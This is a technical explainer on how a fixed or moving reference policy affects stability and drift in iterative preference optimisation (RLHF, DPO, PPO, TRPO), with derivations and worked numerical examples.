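# What a fixed reference policy does for stability in iterative preference optimization

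## What is a reference policy, and what does it mean to keep it fixed over several rounds?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Developers often run preference optimisation in rounds. In each round, the model writes responses, people or another model compare them, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round.

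A reference policy is a second model against which training compares the model being trained. Training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference, and the penalty grows with the distance. A fixed reference remains the starting model through every round, while a moving reference is replaced, at intervals or continuously, by newer versions of the model in training. Researchers disagree about which works better over repeated training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the reference always follows the model, training can oscillate indefinitely or collapse onto a single response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a fixed reference, training can need exponentially many steps to reach a good policy, even from a good starting model.

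### From comparisons to a reward

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. A language model's action is a response, so its policy π is a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

Comparisons are easier to collect than ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another and that scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are noisy too. When labellers picked the happiest of four continuations of a story, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

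The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The assumption is strong because scores put all responses in a single order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, but real preferences can violate this rule.

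A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one, which is to start with the supervised model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost.

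### The objective and its penalty

Training then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats.

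Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference produces each half the time, and training has moved the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. Now let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, so that training has raised the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, which leaves 0.86, well above the 0.5 the policy would get by staying at the reference. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which leaves only 0.16, so staying at the reference would be better.

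Suppose a second round moves the policy from 90% A to 99% A. With the reference fixed at fifty-fifty, the new policy is 0.64 nats away from it. If the reference has been updated to the 90% policy, the distance is 0.07 nats, so at the same β the penalty for the same policy is about nine times smaller.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so software estimates the divergence from responses sampled from the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual implementation, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) receives a penalty of β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference, and the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments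 they set a target divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful text, and let a controller raise β when the divergence was above the target and lower it when it was below.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety where pure reward maximisation would settle on single high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge style and also relied on the penalty's pull toward the pretrained model to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they tested training without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". But the reference protects fluency much better than content. A bug once reversed the sign of their reward but left the pull toward natural language in place,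 and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

The penalty is older than preference training. Control theorists had already studied agents that maximise reward while staying close to a prior policy, which they called KL control, and Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network to write melodies, froze one copy, and trained another on rules of music theory with a penalty for diverging from the frozen one. They objected that reinforcement learning in earlier work had overwritten what the network learned from data. The alternative, a moving reference, already existed. They pointed out that Ψ-learning, a method from 2012, used the previous iteration's policy as its prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the objective from *Sequence Tutor*, where it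 was called "conservative fine-tuning", to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for the recipe above.

Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. From here on, β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and η = 1/β is how far the penalty lets the policy move in one round. Huang and colleagues write the weight as 1/η, which matches this notation. Chen and colleagues write it as 1/β, so their β is η here, and a larger value lets the policy move further from the reference.

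### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution of the penalised objective, which is the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward, and rearranged it to express the reward through the policy. Up to a term that cancels in any comparison, the reward of a response is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one comparison:

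−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

For both the winning and losing responses, the loss measures how much more likely the policy makes the response than the reference does. The loss is small when this gain is much larger for the winning response than for the losing one. The reference is now the baseline for measuring these gains, rather than part of a separate penalty term.

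The choice of reference policy affects the size of each training step. Each comparison's gradient has a weight that is large when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the winner's implied reward rises above the loser's. In the two-response example with β = 1, a comparison that A won has weight 0.5 while the policy still equals the reference, and 0.1 once the policy gives A 90% probability. If that policy becomes the new reference, the weight returns to 0.5, even though neither the policy nor the comparison has changed.

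DPO needs to hold only two models in memory, the policy and the reference, while classic RLHF holds four (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this loss discourages the policy's log-probability ratios between responses from moving far from the reference's.

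### One round, and then the loop

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a round of online preference training into steps that most versions share:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt. In practice this happens for a large batch of prompts.
2. A judge picks the better response of each pair, and the new comparisons join those from earlier rounds.
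3. A reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. DPO-style methods merge this step with the next.
4. The policy trains on the penalised objective, and the result becomes the current policy for the next round.

One reason to run several rounds is that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy writes different text as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried collecting comparisons continuously, retraining the reward model 19 times. Fresh data seemed to matter for summarisation but made no difference on simpler style tasks. The system was so awkward to run that they recommended collecting comparisons in large separate batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the projects behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 with showing significant gains from repeated rounds.

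The four steps don't specify what happens to the reference. If it is fixed, distance in round ten is still measured from the model that entered round one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) instead describes iterative DPO as using each round's finished policy as the next round's reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces two ways to update the reference within a training run. A soft update moves the reference's parameters slightly toward the policy's at every step, while a hard update, or reference reset, copies the policy over the reference every τ steps. Chen and colleagues describe the whole range with one number, α, by making the reference for round t proportional to (π_t)^α · (π_ref)^(1−α), a blend of the current policy and the original reference. At α = 0 the reference is fixed, and at α = 1 the current policy replaces it every round.

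### Four roles in the loop

Besides the reference, from which the penalty measures distance, three other policies take part in training, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The starting point is the set of weights from which a round's training begins. These are usually the weights the previous round produced, but a team could instead return to the supervised model each round and train it on all the comparisons collected so far.

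The sampler generates the responses that go to the judge. In the standard account of DPO, the sampler and the reference are the same supervised model. When the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a substitute reference on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch between sampler and reference. Chen and colleagues control the sampler separately with a parameter λ, the share of samples that come from the current policy, and draw the rest from a fixed source.

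In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm in classic RLHF, the "old" policy is the one that gathered the current batch of experience. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which training makes several passes over each batch before the updated policy gathers the next one. PPO divides the new probability of each action by the old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best setting). This substitute for the trust regions of earlier methods takes less computation. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used two million episodes in batches of 1,024, so the old policy changed roughly 1,950 times in a run while the reference policy stayed fixed.

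The terminology makes it easy to confuse the reference policy with PPO's previous policy. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses "reference policy" for both PPO's previous iterate and the initial supervised model that language-model training anchors to. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) writes the pretrained model with the subscript "old", which is PPO's symbol for the policy of the current batch. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) correctly explain that PPO's clipping limits departure from the previous policy, while the KL penalty limits departure from the reference. The penalty can also operate without clipping. Huang and colleagues analyse a variant that draws fresh samples at every gradient step, so there is no old policy to divide by, but the penalty still limits departure from the reference.

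| Set-up | Reference | Starting point of a round | Sampler | PPO's old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO in a single pass | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues, comparisons collected beforehand | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Updated every batch |
| Ziegler and colleagues, comparisons collected throughout | Fixed | Updated | Updated | Updated every batch |
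| Chen and colleagues, with α = 1 and λ = 0 | Updated every round | None (exact solution) | Fixed | None |
| Huang and colleagues, main PPO variant | Updated every round | Updated every round | Updated every round | Same as the reference |
| Huang and colleagues, fresh samples at each step | Updated every round | Updated every round | Updated every step | None |

### What can go wrong

Complaints that repeated training is unstable, or that it degrades a model, cover several distinct problems.

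- Cycling: the policy keeps changing and never settles. Chen and colleagues show this for preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every response loses to some other.
- Loss of diversity: the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. This can happen even when preferences are perfectly consistent.
- Overoptimisation: the proxy reward, meaning the imperfect score that training uses, rises while the gold reward, a trusted score kept for checking, falls. Xiao and colleagues name response length and style as typical shortcuts. *TPMM-DPO* adds an argument specific to moving references: a policy that noisy comparisons have bent becomes the next round's baseline, and the error carries forward.
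- Forgetting: the model loses abilities that preference training does not exercise. Xiao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for a drop in performance below the supervised model.
- Stalled learning: the policy stops improving although it could once produce better responses. In the example that Huang and colleagues construct, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward and at the same time makes that response exponentially rare, until almost no signal remains to bring it back. A penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. If it is weak enough to let the policy reach the best response eventually, it is also too weak to stop the early loss.

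## Where does training end up when the reference is fixed, and where when it moves?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the exact solution of the penalised objective. Applying that solution to each round shows where training would end if every round reached its optimum. Of the rewards, only the latest would affect the final policy if the reference stayed fixed, but all the rewards so far would add up if training replaced the reference every round.

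### One round

For a single prompt, the objective is Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] )

The term in square brackets becomes a probability distribution after division by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). With π* as the name of that distribution, the objective equals

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

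Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove this for very general sets of responses. They also show that the objective value of any other policy π is below the optimum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The solution is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For two responses A and B,

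ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, training adds 1/β to the log-odds of A over B. When the reference gives them equal probability, A ends at 62% for β = 2, 88% for β = 0.5, and above 99.9% for β = 0.1. B keeps some probability at every β. Training only on successful responses would remove B altogether, so Shu and colleagues treat this common shortcut as a different objective. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

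The penalty also limits how far the optimum can lie from the reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) gives the limit as KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (reward gained)/β. The penalty is zero at the reference, so a policy whose penalty exceeded its gain in reward would score lower than the reference. At β = 0.5 in the example, the expected reward rises by 0.38, which allows a divergence of at most 0.76 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.33 nats.

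### Many rounds

Let π_0 be the starting model and r_n the reward used in round n. If the reference stays at π_0, round n ends at

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(r_n(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Neither the earlier rewards nor the policy at which the round began appears in the formula. Earlier rounds can still matter indirectly, because their comparisons may remain in the data that produce r_n.

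If each round's finished policy becomes the next reference, the solution multiplies the previous policy instead of the starting model. The first round gives π_0·exp(r_1/β), the second multiplies that by exp(r_2/β), and after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp([r_1(y) + r_2(y) + … + r_n(y)]/β)

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this sum for a model that trains in stages, beginning with easy comparisons. The paper presents the reset as an advantage because each stage starts with a KL penalty of zero and the penalty does not build up across stages. However, the reset returns only the measured distance to zero and leaves the policy as far from the starting model as it was before.

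When the reward stays the same over n rounds, the rewards sum to n·r, and a moving reference gives the same policy as a fixed reference with a penalty of β/n. Shu and colleagues prove this equivalence for exact updates. For example, three rounds at β = 0.5 with a moving reference give the same policy as one round at about β = 0.17. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found higher mathematics scores with an updated reference, and describes updating as optimising the reward without regularisation. In the exact formula, that is true only in the limit of many rounds.

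Both kinds of training therefore move along a single path of policies, π_0·exp(a·r), where a larger a means a stronger tilt toward high reward. Any two policies on the path are enough to estimate others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mixes the next-token scores of a trained policy and its reference to approximate the optimum at a different β, without training another model. Each policy on the path earns the highest reward possible at its KL distance from π_0, because it is the exact optimum for some penalty. So if the reward is fixed and training is exact, moving the reference can't improve the trade-off between reward and KL distance from π_0.

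### References that move part of the way

A team can penalise distance from both the current policy π_t and the starting model π_0, with a share α of the penalty on the first and 1 − α on the second. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that these two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty on distance from the geometric mixture π_t^α · π_0^(1−α), rescaled to sum to 1. (Their α is the share on the starting model, which is 1 − α here.) Chen and colleagues use the same mixture to describe references between fixed and fully moving.

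The proof takes one line. Both divergences contain Σ π ln π, and their weights add to 1, so the weighted sum is

Σ π(y) · ( ln π(y) − α ln π_t(y) − (1 − α) ln π_0(y) ),

which is the divergence from the mixture apart from a constant.

Putting the mixture into the one-round solution shows how the tilt changes. Each round keeps a fraction α of the tilt that the policy already had and adds the new reward divided by β:

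π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp([r_n(y) + α·r_(n−1)(y) + α²·r_(n−2)(y) + …]/β)

A reward from k rounds ago has weight α^k. At α = 0.5 it loses half its influence each round, while at α = 0.9 it takes about seven rounds to lose half. If the reward doesn't change, the weights add up to (1 − α^n)/(1 − α) after n rounds, so the total tilt approaches r/[β(1 − α)], the same as at the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty β(1 − α). At α = 0.9, the eventual penalty is a tenth of β.

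The original reference keeps an exponent of 1 in the formula in every round, so the relative probabilities it assigns to responses never lose weight, although rewards can outweigh them. The effect of starting training at a policy other than the reference does fade geometrically. The formula therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Chen and colleagues make when they write that repeated rounds leave the influence of any static source "geometrically diluted".

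### A mistaken reward

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.5. In any round where a flaw in the reward model gives A one extra point, the error adds 2 to A's log-odds. The table shows the probability of A.

| Spurious point | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | Fixed | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
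| Round 1 only | Half-moving (α = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Round 1 only | Replaced every round | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Every round | Fixed | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Every round | Half-moving (α = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Every round | Replaced every round | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

With a fixed reference, correcting the reward also corrects the policy. With a fully moving reference, the policy keeps its preference for A, because the corrected reward scores A and B equally and training no longer changes their probabilities. Returning A's probability to 0.5 would take an error of the same size in favour of B. A fixed reference helps less if nobody corrects the reward. A's probability still ends at 0.88, although further rounds don't make it worse.

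These numbers qualify the warning in *TPMM-DPO* that noise carried into the next reference may grow progressively and make performance oscillate. In the exact formula, a single error stays the same size unless later rounds repeat it, which might happen if a biased policy leads to biased comparisons. Oscillation needs another cause, such as cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

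### Accumulating errors or averaging them

The table uses the same β throughout, which gives the moving reference a much weaker total penalty. Over three rounds, the total penalties are equal if the moving-reference run uses β = 1.5 and the fixed-reference run uses β = 0.5. With these values, both runs reach the same policy when the reward doesn't change. If one round adds a spurious point of reward, the moving-reference policy goes to 0.66 and stays there. The fixed-reference policy finishes at 0.88 if the error is in the last round and at 0.50 if it is earlier. If the error occurs in all three rounds, both policies finish at 0.88.

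More generally, n rounds with a moving reference tilt the starting model by n/β times the average reward, whereas a fixed reference with penalty β/n tilts it by n/β times the latest reward. If each round's reward has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error in the average has standard deviation s/√n. After nine rounds, the moving reference therefore gives a third of the random error that the fixed one does, with the same response to real differences in quality.

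In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) found this effect in value iteration, which repeatedly improves estimates of the future reward from each action. They showed that a KL penalty implicitly averages those estimates, and proved a performance bound in which errors average out instead of accumulating. They studied reinforcement learning in general rather than preference training, and because some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, as they noted, they also ran extensive experiments.

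Averaging reduces errors only if they differ from round to round. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that errors cancel only under specific conditions, for instance when each error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. A constant penalty also weights every round equally, although early errors are typically the largest. The paper therefore uses a larger penalty in rounds with larger errors. In the notation used here, round t contributes r_t/β_t to the tilt, so a higher β_t reduces the lasting effect of an unreliable round.

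Errors may also be correlated, as *StaQ* (2025) points out, because successive rounds often reuse the same network and overlapping data. In the paper's experiments, a weighted average of recent errors became smaller than the latest error as training went on, even in simple environments. But correlation limits how much averaging can help. If any two rounds' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below about 0.71 times that of a single round's error, however many rounds are averaged.

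When a language model is trained for several rounds against one frozen reward model, averaging across rounds does not reduce the reward model's errors, because it makes the same mistakes about the same responses each time. When a team instead retrains the reward model each round on all the comparisons collected so far, r_n already combines evidence from every round, so a fixed reference gets much of the benefit of averaging. The case for averaging through the reference is strongest when each round produces a new reward from new data and discards the old.

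### Moving references as mirror descent

Replacing the reference every round carries out both mirror descent and the proximal point method, with KL divergence as the distance and η = 1/β as the step size. Each step of mirror descent maximises a linear approximation of the objective, minus a penalty for distance from the previous point. The proximal point method uses the same penalty but maximises the objective itself. The two methods are the same here because expected reward, Σ π(y)·r(y), is linear in the policy's probabilities, which makes the approximation exact. They would differ if the reward itself depended on the policy.

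The rewards may change between steps. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse training in which each round uses a new reward that separates expert responses from the model's own. The policy then takes a mirror descent step on that reward, multiplying its current probabilities by exp(r_k/β).

For an unchanging reward, the β/n equivalence leads to a convergence rate. Let p be the probability that the starting model gives one of the best responses, and let J* be the reward of those responses. Consider a policy that samples from the starting model but keeps only the best responses. Its expected reward is J*, and its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p). After t rounds, the trained policy π_t is the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty β/t, so its penalised reward is at least J* − (β/t)·ln(1/p). Its reward without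 the penalty, J(π_t), can only be higher. Hence

J* − J(π_t) ≤ ln(1/p)/(ηt)

Huang and colleagues give the version for many prompts, which replaces 1/p with its average, a quantity they call response coverage. It is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. Only its logarithm enters the bound, so even a starting model that rarely succeeds can lead to a good policy in a moderate number of exact rounds.

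With p = 1% and η = 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 after 93 rounds. A fixed reference would need β of about 0.011 for the same guarantee. The bound is often pessimistic because it must hold even when second-best responses score almost as well as the best. If the best responses score 1 and all others 0, eight rounds are enough.

Shu and colleagues show that expected reward never falls along the exact path. Its rate of increase per unit of tilt equals the variance of the reward under the current policy, so progress slows as the policy settles on responses with similar scores. They also identify an advantage in taking several moderate steps rather than one large one. Both approaches end at the same policy, but each moderate step improves the model that generates the next batch of responses.

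For the same starting model, with p = 1% and a reward gap of 1 but β now set to 0.5, two exact rounds with a moving reference raise the probability of a best response to 7% and then 36%. If eight responses are sampled from the current policy before each of three updates, the chance of seeing at least one best response is 98%. With a fixed reference, that chance is 71%, because the policy stays at 7% after the first update. If all 24 samples came from the starting model, it would be 21%. The 98% and 71% figures assume that the first update already favours the best responses, even if none has yet been sampled. A reward model that generalises well might make that possible, but training on sampled scores alone would not.

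### Results that depend on exact optimisation

All the closed forms above assume that each round reaches the best possible distribution over responses. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on a neural network, using rewards for a limited sample of responses, so the result of a round once again depends on its starting point.

Suppose each round of training covers only half the remaining distance, in log-odds, to that round's optimum. With a fixed reference and a spurious point in round 1 only, the probability of A goes to 0.73, then 0.62, then 0.56, so the error fades over several rounds instead of disappearing at once. This incomplete training is algebraically identical to exact training with a half-moving reference and double the penalty. With a fixed reference, the policy recovers only to the extent that training reaches the new optimum.

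For moving references, small departures from the optimum can compound because each result becomes the basis of the next round. Shu and colleagues account for them by adding β times the average departure to their bound on the average shortfall in reward. More rounds don't remove this term if each round departs by the same amount. Huang and colleagues show how much accuracy is enough to preserve nearly the same convergence rate. With response coverage C and T rounds in total, each round's result should lie within

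1/[64·C·T²·ln(eT)]

nats of its exact target. At C = 6, this is about 0.000008 nats for ten rounds and 0.00000005 for a hundred. Under this condition, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model, for most prompts. The condition is sufficient and may be much stricter than necessary, but it shows that the guarantee does not extend to rounds solved carelessly.

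A moving reference can also do better when optimisation is imperfect. He and colleagues compared standard PPO with versions that penalise distance from both the starting model and the current policy. The two-penalty versions reached higher reward at the same divergence from the starting model. A judge model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, preferred the version without PPO's clipping to standard PPO in 59% of comparisons, and the version with clipping in 60%. Exact optimisation would rule out such a gain, because the fixed-reference optimum already has the highest reward at its divergence, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that resets also lead training to flatter regions, an effect absent from the formula. In these regions, small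 changes to the model barely alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

The limit on drift depends less on exact optimisation than the other results do. Any policy whose penalised reward is at least that of the reference satisfies KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (reward gained)/β, whether or not it is the optimum. If the reference is fixed and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such policy can be more than 1/β nats from the starting model in any round. If the reference moves, the same inequality limits only the latest step. Even if every round is solved exactly and the reward never changes, the corresponding limit on total drift after n rounds is n/β.

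## Is limiting each update the same as limiting total drift?

A penalty toward a moving reference limits only the latest step. Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning limit each step on purpose by keeping every new policy close to the previous one. Their theory proves that a small enough update improves the policy, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves over many updates. It also deals mainly with a problem that disappears when a whole response counts as one action.

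### Conservative policy iteration

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) studies an agent that chooses an action in each of a series of states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A greedy update, which takes the action with the largest estimated advantage in every state, can produce a much worse policy than the one it replaces if the estimates are wrong in some states.

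Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. The new policy follows the greedy policy π′ with probability w and the old policy otherwise:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − w)·π_old(a|s) + w·π′(a|s)

Let G be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let M be the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. With J as the expected discounted reward, scaled to the range of a single reward, they proved that

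J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ [w/(1 − γ)] · [G − 2wγM/(1 − γ(1 − w))]

The term with G is the gain if the new policy visits the same states as the old one, and the term with M accounts for the risk that it visits others. By time t, the agent has taken at least one action from π′ with probability 1 − (1 − w)^t. Before the first such action, its states follow the old policy's distribution, so G gives the correct gain. Afterwards, it may reach states where π′ chooses badly.

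Safe steps can be very small. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and G = 0.1, the paper's formula sets w to 0.0025 and guarantees an improvement of only 0.00125.

### TRPO's bound

Mixtures of policies are unwieldy in practice. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the result to any new policy by replacing w with a distance between the two policies:

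J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s))

- J is the expected discounted reward, this time without scaling.
- L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s)·A_old(s, a). It predicts the new policy's reward on the assumption that the policy visits the same states as the old one.
- ρ_old(s) is the expected number of visits the old policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted.
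- A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy.
- The maximum picks out the state in which the two policies differ most.
- C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals J(π_old), so any policy that raises the right-hand side above J(π_old) has a higher expected reward than the old policy. Repeating the exact maximisation gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never decreases.

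At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, so the penalty allows only very small steps. TRPO instead maximises L while keeping the average KL divergence over visited states below a chosen δ. This gives up the guarantee of steady improvement, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that δ still limits how much performance one update can lose.

### PPO's two versions

PPO replaces the constraint with its clipping rule. With ratio = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and A as the estimated advantage, the clipped version maximises the average of

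min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the band's nearest edge. Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. Raising a good action's ratio above 1 + ε doesn't increase the objective any further, but there is still a gradient for undoing a change that lowered it.

Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in place of clipping. The penalty's weight doubles when an update's divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when it falls below two-thirds of the target. They compared the versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best constant penalty 0.72. The average was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

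PPO's adaptive penalty looks much like the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for language models, but the two control different distances. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for total divergence from the starting model. PPO sets a target for each update, and the measured distance resets to zero when the new policy becomes the old policy for the next iteration. Conservative policy iteration and TRPO also measure only from the previous policy, so a policy that stops at the edge of one trust region becomes the centre of the next.

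### When a whole response is one action

A language model fits this framework in two ways. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and changing an early token changes the context for every later one. If the whole response is one action, the state is just the prompt, which the policy does not influence. The old and new policies are then applied to the same states, so L equals J exactly. This is the γ = 0 case of TRPO's formula, where C is zero and there is no penalty.

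Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of up to T tokens with a single reward at the end. Their penalty is

2 · R_max · T(T − 1) · D²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) At T = 1 the penalty is zero. At T = 1,000, with rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 0.001, it is about 2, more than any possible improvement, so the bound guarantees nothing.

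Treating the response as one action leaves two other problems. One is sampling noise, because the new policy is evaluated during training on a limited batch sampled from the old policy. Suppose the old policy gives a response 1% probability and the new policy gives it 50%. Each time the response appears, it counts 50 times, and a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of not containing it. Small steps avoid such extreme weights. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the variance of the ratio as an approximate measure of the divergence between nearby policies. A KL step of 0.01 nats corresponds to a variance of about 0.02, so every sample counts almost equally.

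However, small steps don't remove sampling noise. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested PPO on a problem with one state and 100 actions. One action had an average reward of 1, half had about 0.5, and the rest had none. When a batch missed the best action, clipped training raised the probability of the mediocre ones, which made the best action less likely to appear in the next batch. About half the runs settled on a mediocre action. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth still left 15% of runs stuck, but all 20 runs with a KL penalty toward the previous policy found the best action.

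The other problem is error in the reward. If a reward model overrates a response, the error enters both J and L, and the theorem guarantees progress on the wrong quantity. The distance between successive policies does not measure how far the current policy has moved from the responses the reward model was trained on.

### How small steps add up

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved:

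KL ≈ ½ · dᵀFd

A small change d in the model's parameters produces a divergence of about ½dᵀFd, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change affects the output probabilities. If we define the length of a step as √(dᵀFd), a step with divergence δ has length √(2δ). If n such steps point the same way, their lengths add up to n√(2δ), which gives a total divergence of about n²δ. If their directions are random, the squared lengths add up instead, and the total divergence averages about nδ.

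Runs that obey the same limit on each update can drift by very different amounts. With a limit of δ = 0.01 nats per update and n = 100 updates, the total drift is 100 nats if all the steps go in one direction, about 1 nat if their directions are random, and zero if they cancel in pairs.

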